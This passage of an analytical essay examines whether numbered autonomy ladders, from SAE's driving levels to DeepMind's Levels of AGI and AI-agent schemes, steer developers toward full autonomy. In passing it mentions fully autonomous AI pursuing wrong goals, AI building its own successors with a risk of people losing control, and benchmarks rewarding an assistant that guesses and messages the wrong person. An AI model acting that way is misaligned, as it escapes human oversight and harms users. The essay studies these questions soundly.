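The levels also don't give the order in which vehicles appear. Stayton and Stilgoe point out that London's Docklands Light Railway has had no drivers on board since it opened in 1987. Low-speed automated shuttles, which developers often call Level 4, also had no earlier human driver to replace. Safe Self Drive's *The 6 Levels of Autonomous Driving Explained* (2026) describes Level 3 as stalling among consumers while Level 4 taxis expand across major cities, but the site is anonymous, so this is weak evidence about the market. Regulators haven't dismissed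 Level 3 as a temporary stage. TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026) reports that China's first mandatory safety standard for automated driving covers both Levels 3 and 4.

### Whether technology has a direction

David Mindell, a historian and engineer at MIT who has piloted undersea vehicles, argues that people choose which kinds of progress to pursue. "There is no natural kind of progress," he told IEEE Spectrum in an interview about his 2015 book *Our Robots, Ourselves*. He rejects the view that the details of Level 3 matter little because machines will keep taking over work from people and the ladder just describes this. He considers collaboration more promising, with a human operator giving the machine different amounts of autonomy at different moments.

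Mindell's best example is the space race. Soviet spacecraft of the 1960s and 1970s were more automated than NASA's, and Mindell says this was mainly because their computers were less advanced. The digital computers in the Apollo programme let NASA keep astronauts involved in a subtler way. If Mindell is right about the history, this example is enough to show that the most automated machine is not always the most advanced.

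Mindell keeps Sheridan's ten-level scale but moves the goal from the end to the middle. His target, the "perfect five", is trusted and flexible collaboration between people and machines. He complains that robotics as a field still treats full autonomy as the ultimate goal.

Mindell's broader historical claim is less secure. He says his book contains 30 to 40 cases of people thinking full autonomy was imminent, and that in every one human judgement tempered it. But he chose the cases, and his forecast for cars has not held up well. He expected fully autonomous vehicles in niches with well-controlled conditions, such as Disney World, college campuses and military bases. Level 4 taxis now carry passengers through large cities, where conditions are much less controlled than on a campus. They still operate within limits, so they don't show that Level 5 is coming.

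Mindell's argument also doesn't rule out machines doing a larger share of the driving each decade, which may well happen because of labour costs or because people would rather read than drive. Such a trend can continue for a long time without having a built-in end, and it can stop if the reasons for it change.

Mindell and Stayton are not independent witnesses. Mindell was one of the two supervisors of Stayton's thesis, which cites him often.

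### Whether people read AI ladders the same way

Ladders for AI agents have many of the same features, and some of their creators deliberately copied them from the levels of driving automation. In January 2026 the entrepreneur Dan Shapiro proposed levels for AI programming modelled on the driving levels. He writes in *The Five Levels* (Shapiro, 2026) that he has seen dozens of companies struggle to use AI to write code, and that "each one has moved through five clear tiers of automation".

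The names on Shapiro's ladder suggest progress even more strongly than "partial" and "full" do. *The Five Levels*, Willison's (2026) blog post about the proposal, lists them as "spicy autocomplete", the coding intern, the junior developer, the developer, the engineering team and, at the top, the "dark factory". Interns and junior developers hope to be promoted. As the levels rise, the human moves from reviewing every line to managing the agents that do the work.

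Two other statements from 2026 describe the levels as a path. In June, the software company Dash0 (2026) published a guide with a section headed "Why No Steps Can Be Skipped", which says that treating the levels as a menu is a common mistake. *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, published on 2 July by the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026), describes six levels of working with AI agents, calls the climb "a shift that we're all going through", and groups the levels into three eras that "we all pass through". Factory's undated white paper, *Autonomy Maturity Model*, likewise describes organisations progressing through five levels to a "self-sustaining software factory". Factory sells software agents, so it has an obvious interest in customers wanting to reach the top level.

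People who deny that higher is always better are just as easy to find, and Feng and colleagues did so in 2025. AInauten's news summary *The 5 Levels of AI Coding Autonomy Explained* (4 July 2026) reports Cole Medin's view that full autonomy isn't always the most practical aim and that the best setup often balances automation with oversight. The summary begins by granting that full autonomy "may sound like the ultimate goal", which suggests that its writer expected readers to think so. An undated guide by drompincen, in *AI Coding Maturity Framework*, tells teams not to "race to Level 5 everywhere" and recommends lower levels for systems that move money or control access.

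Osmani also warns against "autonomy as status", where a high level becomes a badge and people give agents more freedom than their checks can support. Osmani recommends Level 0 for delicate work and says that engineers normally move between several levels in a day. The same article thus describes the levels both as a climb that everyone is making and as a set of options for different tasks.

These examples show that some people read AI ladders as paths, but not how common this reading is. They come from a handful of companies and enthusiasts, mostly writing about programming, and searching for such statements favors those that mention levels. A survey could measure this better by showing people the same descriptions with and without level numbers, then asking which system is the most advanced and which they would want.

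The Dash0 guide also shows that the second premise contains two claims. Dash0 reads the order as progress, because it thinks companies have to go through the levels in sequence, but it expects high-risk services, such as billing and customer data, to stay with human reviewers "indefinitely". It has a level 3.5 for companies that let AI changes through automatically only on routine services, although SAE forbids fractional levels for cars. Dash0 calls that level the most important one in its table and warns against treating it as a halfway point to Level 4.

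## The reply that levels only describe what a system can do

Defenders of autonomy ladders can reply that including full autonomy as a level does not mean recommending it, just as ranking hurricanes from category 1 to category 5 does not imply that stronger hurricanes are better. A scale that covers every way of dividing work between people and machines has to include the one in which machines do everything, and leaving it out would make the scale less complete without making it more neutral.

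Stayton and Stilgoe, who are critics of the levels, accept part of this reply. They write that the ten-level scale Endsley and Kaber developed in the late 1990s was meant to get designers to think about different ways of splitting up a task so that the human and the machine would work reliably together, not to push them towards high automation.

SAE International makes this reply in J3016, the standard that defines the driving levels. In the 2021 edition, SAE calls the levels "descriptive and informative, rather than normative". It says that if a driving feature occasionally relies on a person at a remote centre to take over, it would be right to conclude that the feature isn't Level 4, but wrong to conclude that it is therefore "unsafe" or "non-compliant".

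"Normative" has two meanings that are easy to confuse here. In engineering standards it usually refers to text that sets requirements, while philosophers use it for claims about what is good or what people ought to do. SAE's explanation is mostly about requirements. J3016 is a set of agreed definitions, so a car can't fail it. SAE answers the critics in a separate passage, where it denies that Level 4 is "better" than Level 3.

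Even if the levels are purely descriptive, the reply could still be wrong that they describe what a system can do. A restaurant menu, for example, describes what the kitchen has decided to serve, not everything the cook can make.

### What a driving level records

SAE says that the levels in its J3016 standard are "assigned, rather than measured", and the manufacturer assigns them. The standard includes a flow chart for finding a feature's level. The level depends on which parts of the driving the feature performs, whether it deals with its own failures and whether it works only under certain conditions. SAE notes that the information needed to answer the chart's questions "cannot be empirically derived", so no set of tests could conclusively establish a feature's level.

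An engineer who watched a car steer itself through motorway traffic for a month without incident could not tell whether it was Level 2 or Level 4. The levels differ in whether the person in the driver's seat has to watch the road and in who has to respond if something fails. To find out, the engineer would have to ask the manufacturer or read the owner's manual.

SAE applies the rule even where the results look odd. A prototype designed for Level 4 stays at Level 4 while a test driver supervises it, because the level reflects the intended design of the finished product. A year before this edition, Stayton and Stilgoe argued instead that such a car can be no higher than Level 3 in practice if it needs a backup driver to stay safe. A cyclist who meets the car today would find their classification more useful, but SAE's is better for understanding what the company is trying to build.

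Capability and level do not always match in a finished car either. SAE describes a Level 3 feature that can bring the car to a safe stop in most foreseeable situations, but not all. It is nearly as capable as a Level 4 feature but remains at Level 3 because it sometimes relies on a person. One car may offer cruise control at Level 1, motorway assistance at Level 2, a traffic-jam feature at Level 3 and automated parking at Level 4, all running on much of the same hardware and software.

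Capability does matter to the levels. SAE says that the elements of each level indicate minimum capabilities, and a manufacturer could not honestly assign Level 4 to a feature that could not stop safely by itself. The limits on where a feature works also generally reflect what the technology can do. But SAE adds in a footnote that a manufacturer may set those limits for business reasons, such as revenue or risk management. A company could therefore keep a system at Level 4 even if the system could do more.

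SAE has not always kept to this distinction in its publicity. SAE International's *SAE updates J3016 automated driving graphic* (2019), a news item about a consumer chart, calls the standard the industry's most-cited reference for automated-vehicle "capabilities" and describes Level 5 as "full vehicle autonomy". The 2021 edition of the standard avoids the word "autonomous", partly because even the most advanced driving systems obey their users' commands.

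So a driving level mainly records a design intention, which weakens the comparison with a thermometer, since a temperature reading doesn't record anyone's intention. "Level 4" on a prototype means that its manufacturer is aiming for Level 4, but only for that product. Nothing in the definitions implies that a company satisfied with its Level 2 feature should aim for a higher level.

The claim that levels describe what a system can do is mostly untrue of the best-known ladder, but it fits some ladders for AI agents better. Lassiter and Bent define autonomy as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance, and they collect metrics and benchmarks for testing agents. A level on such a scale could be a measured ability.

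### Capability and autonomy in *Levels of AGI*

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, makes the most careful attempt to separate capability from autonomy. It proposes levels for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it describes as AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks, and uses one table for capability and another for autonomy.

The capability table ranks performance against people with the relevant skill. "Competent" means at least as good as the median skilled adult, "expert" means the top 10 percent, and "superhuman" means better than everyone. The first version called the top 1 percent "virtuoso", and the latest, from September 2025, calls it "exceptional". Below these, "emerging" AI is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. Each level applies separately to narrow systems, which handle a limited set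 of tasks, and to general ones.

The autonomy table describes how people and AI work together, and pairs each arrangement with the capability that would make it likely to succeed:

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Capability that makes it likely | Example of a new risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no AI | Human does everything | None | None |
| 1, tool | Human controls the task and uses AI for mundane parts | Competent narrow AI | Loss of skills |
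| 2, consultant | AI does substantial work, but only when a human calls on it | Expert narrow AI or emerging AGI | Too much trust in the AI |
| 3, collaborator | Human and AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals | Expert narrow AI or competent AGI | People forming one-sided relationships with AI |
| 4, expert | AI leads, while the human guides it or does sub-tasks | Expert AGI | Mass loss of jobs |
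| 5, agent | AI is fully autonomous | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence | AI pursuing the wrong goals |

Chess shows why separate tables for performance and autonomy are better than a single one. Morris and colleagues class Stockfish, a chess program that can beat every human, as superhuman, the top performance level for a narrow system. But they put training with a chess-playing AI at autonomy level 3, because the player and the program work together.

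Morris and colleagues say that greater capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy but does not determine which one people choose. As in the email assistant example, capability sets an upper limit on how much autonomy it is sensible to permit. They add that the right level "need not be the maximum achievable" and that the risk of each level is one consideration in choosing it.

They even make a case for using no AI at all. They suggest that once Level 5 cars are widely available, people may still want cars without automation for teaching learners, for driving tests or for pleasure. A manual car would also be safer when sensors fail or the weather is extreme. Similarly, people might develop an AGI and choose not to deploy it autonomously, or vary its autonomy with the circumstances.

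Morris and colleagues' definition of AGI supports this separation of capability from autonomy because it depends on what a system can do, not on whether anyone has deployed it. OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people at most economically valuable work, so a company pursuing AGI in that sense is pursuing autonomy by definition. A company using Morris and colleagues' definition could stop at a very capable consultant. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, also describes their autonomy levels as a separate dimension, not a condition for the other levels.

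Their autonomy table is still not entirely neutral. "Unlock" is a word from video games, where players generally want to unlock the next level. The table also contains forecasts, since Morris and colleagues call a level unlocked when it is possible or likely that people will successfully deploy and adopt it. In defining level 5, they implicitly assume that the AI behaves as its users intend without constant oversight and knows when to consult them. This makes level 5 look safer than full autonomy would be for an AI without those qualities, although the table lists misaligned goals among the risks.

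The capability levels are more explicitly about progress. The paper's full title refers to "Progress on the Path to AGI", and Morris and colleagues cite the driving levels as a model because those levels allowed clear discussion of "policy and progress". They also hope that shared definitions will help researchers identify goals. This doesn't contradict what they write about autonomy, because someone can want AI to become as capable as possible and still want people to make the decisions.

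### How a description becomes a target

Fourteen mountains are more than 8,000 metres high. A list of them gives only their heights, yet climbers devote years to climbing all fourteen. Gyachung Kang, at 7,952 metres, gets far less attention. If mountaineers had chosen a round number of feet instead, they might be collecting a different set of mountains. The list is accurate and contains no recommendations, but it influences what people count as an achievement.

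Autonomy levels can work in the same way. A Level 4 taxi service stays at Level 4 if it expands from one city to twenty, and a Level 2 feature stays at Level 2 if engineers halve the number of crashes involving it. But if they redesign the feature so that the driver may look away, it moves up. A company that measures its progress in levels would have none to report for the first two changes, even if they did the public more good than the third.

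The levels make full autonomy look like the goal only if somebody decides to measure progress with them. A doctor treating a fever doesn't aim for the bottom of the thermometer, because she already knows roughly what the patient's temperature should be. People who are new to a technology often have no such independent idea of how much autonomy is right, so they may take the top of the scale as the goal.

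Stayton and Stilgoe cite the historian Lee Vinsel's view that standards are both ways of classifying things and attempts to shape the technological future. SAE's stated purposes partly support this view, since they include settling questions of scope for laws and regulations and providing a framework for technical requirements. SAE's magazine also ran an interview with Barbara Wendling, who chairs the committee responsible for J3016, under the headline *Amending the Automated-driving 'Constitution'*. A headline is weak evidence, but this one suggests that the document has more authority than a tool that only describes what systems can do.

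Saying that levels describe capability doesn't help either, because the top level of a capability ranking can still become the goal. *Toward Embodied AGI* (2025) draws on both the driving levels and *Levels of AGI* for its "five-stage roadmap" for robots. Its levels rank abilities, such as how well a robot copes with new tasks and how quickly it responds. At L1 a robot reliably does one job, such as grasping objects. L5, which the paper calls "the ultimate goal", is an all-purpose robot that can meet a wide range of daily human needs.

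Other papers treat DeepMind's capability levels in much the same way. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) calls them "important stages on the path toward general intelligence". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) describes them as levels of "achievement of target characteristics". Supporters and opponents of AGI as a goal thus both read the levels as steps towards it, and the original paper's title supports that reading.

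People usually want machines to be more capable, so a scale of capability can lead them to prefer the top. Defenders would have a stronger reply if they said, as SAE does in the details of J3016, that the levels describe how the driver and the system divide the work of driving. A Level 2 feature would then be a different arrangement between car and driver, not simply a less capable Level 4 feature.

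### Why the disclaimer gets lost

The 2018 edition of SAE International's standard, published in June, already included the principle that the levels should be descriptive and not normative. Late that year, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, presented the levels on its website under the heading "The Road to Full Automation". In *Automated Vehicles for Safety*, it predicted that self-driving vehicles would reach American roads "by progressing through six levels" of technological advances. This prediction describes an order of deployment, which SAE had just said the levels do not represent.

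By July 2026 NHTSA had dropped the prediction. It now says only that cars which drive people "may offer transformative safety opportunities at their maturity", and that drivers will continue to share responsibility for the foreseeable future. But the levels still appear under the same heading. The page also says that NHTSA follows industry standards by not using the term "self-driving" for higher levels of automation. SAE discourages that term too, so NHTSA seems to have taken the industry's advice about vocabulary but not its warning about the order of the levels.

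Most people who use the levels lack NHTSA's expertise and its reasons to study the standard. Kim (2026) observes that J3016 targets technical experts and that its language makes no allowance for the media and the wider public, who are also part of its audience. SAE aimed more broadly than Kim suggests, since its guiding principles say the document should be useful in "media, and public discourse". That makes it harder for SAE to disclaim responsibility for public misreadings.

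In *Safe Autonomy*, a proposal for simpler labels, PAVE blames much of the confusion about the levels on their engineering perspective, which differs from a driver's. It points out that a higher number means the technology has more control, but not necessarily that it is safer.

Another cause is that the numbers are convenient. SAE recommends standard levels partly as a "useful short-hand that saves considerable time and effort", and shorthand saves time by leaving things out. According to SAE, an accurate description of a feature at Levels 1 to 4 has to give its operating conditions as well as its level, but people often give only the level. Stayton and Stilgoe note that people described both Waymo's cars on public roads in Arizona and slow shuttles on separate tracks at Heathrow Airport as Level 4, though the two had little in common. If speakers leave out the operating conditions, which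 are part of the description, they are unlikely to add a disclaimer about how to read the level.

### What a scale implies and how people use it

The reply refutes the charge that ladders logically imply a goal. The fact that a Level 5 car needs no human driver does not entail that cars should reach Level 5; that conclusion requires a further premise about what is good. Mitchell and colleagues, for example, use a ladder to specify the agents that nobody should build. Their argument is consistent, but it would contradict itself if listing a top level amounted to recommending it.

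Clarifying what the levels mean doesn't resolve the criticism that people use them as goals. NHTSA's page summarised the individual levels fairly accurately and still presented them as steps towards full automation. Defenders can fairly blame readers for some of this, but SAE has known about the misreading since at least 2018, when it added its clarification, and it still numbered the levels from 0 to 5 in the 2021 edition.

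## Whether level schemes influence what gets built

The critique's third premise, that reading the levels as progress affects what developers build, is causal. It implies that developers would have built something else without the numbered levels, or with levels that people read differently.

No one can observe how car engineering would have developed over the last fifteen years without the levels. If a company talks about Level 4 and builds Level 4 cars, that is weak evidence that the levels influenced it, since it may have chosen the car first and the label afterwards. Better evidence would be a planning document in which a company turned down a profitable design because it would not raise the level, or a change of plans soon after a scheme appeared. The most useful cases are those where the levels and the market would lead to different products, because otherwise either could explain what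 the company built.

Levels could influence developers by giving engineers their next milestone, or by giving investors and journalists a measure of success. They may also encourage researchers to test what a system can do without help.

### Levels as milestones

Numbered levels might lead a team that has finished a Level 2 feature to start on Level 3. A commentator on Robohub, a robotics website, made a version of this argument in April 2018. The commentator thought that the levels had affected product development once people had them in mind, and that numbering them amounted to predicting that companies would build them in order. This is plausible, but it is one person's opinion of how engineers responded, and confirming it would require evidence from the engineers' own plans.

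In *Talking about automated vehicles*, Hopkins and Schwanen (2021) argue that the driving levels have "performative effects", some intended and some not. A description is performative when using it changes the thing it describes, as when a rumour that a bank is failing makes its customers withdraw their money. Talk about automated vehicles began among engineers and spread to lawyers, insurers, planners and the public, and the levels became the dominant way of classifying the vehicles. Hopkins and Schwanen conclude that experts and a focus on technology have dominated the discussion, and they want more attention to particular places and to the social side of transport.

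The critics work by examining the published schemes, mainly SAE's, which is a good way to find questions the levels leave out. A town planner who asks only what level a shuttle has reached may never ask whether the town would be better off with more buses. But this method can't show that a manufacturer changed a design because of the levels, so the findings are mostly about how people talk.

*Sociotechnical expectations of vehicle automation in the UK trucking sector*, a later paper by the same two researchers (Hopkins and Schwanen, 2023), draws on 61 interviews with lorry drivers, company managers, industry representatives and government officials about what they expected. Hopkins and Schwanen write that technological development has concentrated on full automation or something close to it, which "supposedly" brings the largest benefits. The interviewees' expectations depended strongly on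 their working experience. They agreed that automation would come more quickly and easily on motorways than on other roads, but disagreed about what drivers would still do and whether lorries could practically travel in close convoys.

If the levels strongly influenced the whole industry, the people interviewed would probably have had more uniform expectations. But most of them operate lorries and don't design them, so the interviews provide little evidence about engineers.

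Levels can also give companies a reason to limit automation. Canellas and Haga reported that many US states allowed automation up to Level 2 without formal regulation. A manufacturer that wanted to avoid new rules could therefore keep a feature at Level 2 and leave the driver responsible, even if the technology could do more. The levels would then influence design by discouraging further automation, which is the opposite of what worries the critics.

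### What investors and journalists count as an advance

Research on expectations suggests how levels might affect funding. Hopkins and Schwanen explain that shared expectations about a technology can give designers and entrepreneurs a common purpose and help them secure money and political support. They can also take momentum away from alternatives. If investors are waiting for the next level, a company with a much safer Level 2 feature may struggle to interest them. Showing that this happens would require evidence that work that changes a system's level attracts more money than equally valuable work that doesn't.

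The levels have reached people who advise on what to build. Gartner, a business research company, publishes a "hype cycle", a chart of how expectations for new technologies rise and fall. The chart first had a single entry for autonomous vehicles and later focused on Levels 4 and 5. In 2019 Gartner put Level 5 at the "peak of inflated expectations" and Level 4 in the "trough of disillusionment". By 2020 it had dropped vehicle automation from the chart. Gartner was using the levels to warn readers that expectations for Level 5 exceeded what the technology could do, rather than to encourage investment in it.

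OpenAI has a scheme of its own, which became public in July 2024. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving*, the company devised five levels to track its progress towards AI that can outperform humans. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) gives the definitions:

1. Chatbots: AI with conversational language
2. Reasoners: human-level problem-solving
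3. Agents: systems that can take actions
4. Innovators: AI that can aid in invention
5. Organizations: AI that can do the work of an organisation

PYMNTS, a business news site, reported that OpenAI placed itself at level 1 and believed it was close to level 2. Level 3 meant systems that could act on a user's behalf for several days. OpenAI planned to show the levels to investors.

This list is only partly an autonomy ladder, and it looks more like a company's plan or forecast than a classification. The first two levels are about capability, the third is partly about working for a long time without people, and the fifth is about replacing a whole organisation's work. It isn't obvious why the levels should come in this order, since plenty of organisations run well without inventing anything.

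OpenAI's next products followed the order of its levels. It released its first reasoning model in September 2024 and Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, in January 2025. But Axios had already reported in July 2024 that OpenAI's researchers believed they were close to human-level reasoning, so the company was working on level 2 when it named that level. The levels probably reflected OpenAI's research plans more than they influenced them. OpenAI's intention to show the levels to investors is evidence of whom it wanted to impress, but it doesn't show that any investor acted differently as a result.

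A clearer case of a definition with financial stakes is based on profit, not autonomy. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* cites reports from December 2024 about an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI only once it had developed systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits.

### Tests with nobody to ask

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. Feng and colleagues point out that benchmarks for agents mostly measure how accurately an agent completes tasks alone. They think this is likely part of why research still concentrates on automating tasks. Their examples of such benchmarks include OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks on ordinary computer applications, and TheAgentCompany, whose 175 tasks imitate the work of an employee at a software company.

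A test of this kind gives no credit for asking a person a good question. Suppose two email assistants each receive 100 requests. Both handle the 70 clear ones correctly. The other 30 are ambiguous, such as "tell Sam the meeting is off" from an owner who knows two Sams. The first assistant guesses, gets half of them right and scores 85. The second asks which Sam. It would get all 100 right if an owner were there to answer, but the test has nobody to answer, so it can't finish those 30 tasks and scores 70. The first assistant scores higher even though it sends 15 messages to the wrong person and the second sends none. A developer who wanted a better score would teach the second assistant to guess.

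Benchmarks could push developers towards autonomy in this way. Researchers could test this by checking whether agents ask fewer useful questions after developers tune them for such benchmarks. Feng and colleagues make no such comparison.

Autonomy ladders are also probably not responsible for the benchmarks. People are slow and expensive, and they answer the same question differently on different days, so researchers have practical reasons to leave them out of a test. Some tests of unaided work exist because of worries about autonomy. Feng and colleagues note that the safety frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind treat the ability to complete certain tasks autonomously as a risk threshold. They object that this can mislead, because an agent that can make money after one click of approval is about as risky as one that needs no approval.

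Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" instead. The agent first tries the tasks alone. If it misses a target success rate, a standby user gives simple approvals and then more advice until the agent reaches the target. This measures the least human involvement the agent needs to succeed. With a target of 90, neither email assistant would pass alone, but the second would pass once somebody answered its questions. Feng and colleagues report no results from this procedure. It would still rank agents by how little help they need, so it would not reward a well-chosen question more than a needless one.

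Anthropic uses unaided work as a measure of its own progress. The company's *When AI builds itself*, with data up to May 2026, says the length of tasks that AI models can reliably complete on their own has been doubling roughly every four months. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could do software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later, Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks that take a person 12 hours.

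Anthropic also reports how often sessions with its programming agent succeed. Another copy of Claude judges each session and counts it as a success only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. A session in which an engineer corrected the agent twice and ended up with excellent code would not count. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

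Another of the company's tests compares models' decisions with those of its researchers. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction, and asked various models what they would do next. Its best model had the better suggestion 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Anthropic chose moments when the researcher's decision left room for improvement, so these figures don't mean that the model has better judgement in general. They also don't measure whether a researcher who discussed the decision with the model would have done better than either alone.

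Anthropic presents its history as a series of unnumbered stages, from chatbots to coding agents to autonomous agents. The last stage, which has no date, is "closing the loop", when AI could build and train its own successors. Anthropic says that AI that fully builds itself is not inevitable and might increase the risk of people losing control. A leading AI company can evidently measure progress by autonomy without a numbered ladder, even while it worries about where that progress leads.

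### Cheaper labour as a rival explanation

Developers may pursue autonomy simply because labour is expensive. Hopkins and Schwanen report that drivers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of running lorries. A company saves little of this if a driver must still watch the road while the lorry steers itself, but it could save most of it with nobody on board, minus the cost of any remote supervision. Employers buying AI agents have a similar reason to prefer ones that don't need someone to approve every step.

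This explanation makes a more specific prediction than the levels do. For a haulage company, going from Level 3 to Level 4 is worth far more than going from Level 2 to Level 3, because at Level 3 somebody still has to sit in the cab. If companies simply wanted a higher number, the two steps would be equally attractive. A taxi company has already stopped paying drivers at Level 4, so labour costs give it little reason to go on to Level 5.

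Cost can't fully explain what gets built. Private car owners don't pay anyone to drive, so their demand for automation must come from something else, such as convenience or safety. Companies that want to save on wages can also do so in different ways. For example, one remote operator could look after several lorries, much as the Defense Science Board suggested for small drones. Levels may also add to the influence of cost, for example by helping a start-up persuade investors that the savings are only one step away.

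### Waymo and Level 5

In 2018 John Krafcik, then head of Waymo, dismissed Level 5 as "sort of silly" to think about, though Waymo was one of the companies that might have been expected to want it most. Waymo went on to build a driverless taxi service that works only within set areas. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that the service had reached 14 cities by early September 2026. In late October, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) described further growth in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area.

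The company announces its progress in terms of new cities and service areas, and it has kept expanding while remaining at Level 4. This is good evidence against the idea that every developer feels strong pressure to reach the top level.

Waymo's example is much weaker evidence against the critics' broader worry about the removal of people. Krafcik rejected unlimited operating conditions, not driverless cars, and Waymo's taxis already have no driver. In *From the road* (2026), Waymo calls its rides "fully autonomous". A critic could therefore say that Waymo moved up the levels only as far as it needed to remove the driver.

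A bigger problem for that critic is that Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009, five years before SAE published its levels. The levels may have affected how Waymo later described its cars or raised money, but they can't have given Google the idea of removing the driver.

### The parallel argument about AGI

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make a similar argument about AI research as a whole. They object to making AGI the field's single distant goal. They describe six "traps" that make it harder to choose good goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each of them worse.

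Several of the traps apply equally to full autonomy. The "illusion of consensus" arises when people use the same term for different things and wrongly believe they agree. "Presuming value-neutrality" means treating a goal as purely technical when it involves political or ethical choices. In a "goal lottery", luck or incentives lead people to adopt a goal with too little merit.

Their examples of goal lotteries are the most relevant to the third premise. Researchers chase top benchmark scores because these bring money and reputation, even though the scores are a poor guide to how well a model works in real use. For decades the field neglected deep learning, the method behind today's AI models, while industry invested in expert systems. Deep learning's later revival owed a lot to hardware that happened to suit it. So a research field can follow a poor goal for a long time. But neither example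 involves a numbered scale, and the role of hardware shows that many other things also determine what people build.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend pursuing many specific goals at once and including a wider range of people in choosing them. A hospital that followed this advice might ask for software that halves the time patients wait for a reply while a nurse still checks each message. That goal determines how much autonomy the software needs without reference to an autonomy ladder.

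"Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research" also considers the reply that AGI only needs a better definition. It allows that levels like those of Morris and colleagues could help if whoever sets the standard ties it openly to specific risks. Its main answer is that people want AGI as a goal because it promises one unifying vision, which conflicts with having many goals. It adds that the term has acquired a cultural significance that careful definitions can't remove. The same may be true of "full autonomy", which would help explain why SAE's clarifications have had so little effect. Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh co-wrote both this paper and the position paper against fully autonomous agents, so the two papers are not independent support for the critique.

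### Evidence beyond correlation

In the clearest case of levels changing what people did, described by Jamieson and Skraaning, airlines for a time wrote a hierarchy of levels into their policies. There is little doubt that this affected pilots' behavior, because the policies specified how to use the equipment. But that equipment already existed, so the case doesn't show whether levels influence what manufacturers build.

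The Defense Science Board complained about levels being used as a development roadmap, and it was well placed to see how the US military used them. But it had no comparable military programme without levels to compare with those it saw. For cars and AI agents, the evidence is mostly that developers who talk about levels also pursue autonomy, and labour costs alone could explain why they pursue it.

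In September 2026, SAE decided to drop level names such as "partial" and "full". This may eventually provide a weak test of whether the names influence what gets built, though the numbers remain and vehicle plans take years to change. A company could learn more by giving a dozen teams the same design problem, showing only half of them a chart of levels, and comparing how much each design leaves for people to do.

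## The reply that autonomy can be chosen for each deployment

Feng and colleagues object to treating autonomy as an "inevitable consequence" of growing capability. They argue that developers can decide how much an agent does without its user, even while its abilities and surroundings stay the same. A bank could let an agent sort its post unsupervised and make the same agent ask before paying a bill. On this view, full autonomy looks less like a natural endpoint than it would if each better model left people with less to do.

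If this reply is right, no level is the endpoint for every agent, because the best level depends on the use. But the reply answers the critics only if someone actually has the choice and makes it.

### One agent in five user roles

Feng and colleagues illustrate the choice with an agent that shares an ordinary computer with its user and can operate programs, browse the web, run code and write documents. The user asks the agent for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The model, tools, computer and request stay the same at all five levels, and only the user's role changes.

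At level 1, the user is an operator and plans the work. The agent suggests search terms when the user opens a web browser, can summarise a report the user is reading, and offers to complete the lines when the user starts writing code to chart data. It doesn't act on its suggestions until the user accepts them.

At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it directly. The user assigns the reading to the agent and keeps the hypotheses and data analysis. They work in parallel and add their findings to a shared document. When the agent can't get past a paywall, it tells the user, who decides to skip the article. The user can take over any of the agent's work at any point.

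At level 3, the agent leads and the user is a consultant. The user can no longer edit the plan or take over, but can ask for changes. For example, if the user asks to see the research questions before any data analysis, the agent removes the analysis from its plan. The agent also asks the user which parts of the literature to explore further and checks its references with them.

At level 4 the user is an approver. The agent displays its plan but doesn't ask for comments. It chooses the datasets itself and contacts the user only when it is stuck or needs approval, for example when a website requires a password. Before compiling the report, it proposes a casual format with bullet points, which the user can accept or reject. A level 3 agent might instead ask what the user wants from the report.

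At level 5 the user is an observer. The agent produces the whole report, including the code and charts, and rewrites it several times. The user can read the activity logs and press an emergency switch that stops everything, but can't tell the agent that it has misunderstood the question.

The example makes it plausible that one agent could work at any of the five levels. But it is a thought experiment, and Feng and colleagues don't compare the five reports, though a developer choosing a level would most want to know how they differ. They recommend level 1 for high-stakes work that needs expertise, and level 4 for tasks with many small decisions where mistakes do little harm. They think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, although it may be justified where human intervention would make the result worse or where the agent works in a closed environment.

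An agent's capability still limits which autonomy levels are sensible, as Morris and colleagues also held. A weak agent at level 5 would produce a bad report, and nobody would be able to improve it.

### Certificates that set a maximum

Feng and colleagues also propose "autonomy certificates", which would make a developer's choice visible to others. A certificate states the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. To get one, the developer gives an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The outside body could be a government institute, a non-profit or a company. It runs its own private tests, then either issues the certificate or asks for a revised agent or better evidence.

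The developer has to renew the certificate after changing the agent or its environment. If the research agent gained a tool for altering databases, for example, it should ask for approval in new situations.

Other developers could use the certificates to decide which agents to combine. A group of only level 1 agents would get nothing done, because each would be waiting for instructions. A group of level 5 agents might communicate so little that people would find it hard to steer or audit.

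A certificate uses the ladder to set a limit, much as a road sign sets a speed limit, and nothing about it implies that every agent should go as high as it can. (Drivers do tend to treat the speed limit as the normal speed, so this may not entirely reassure the critics.)

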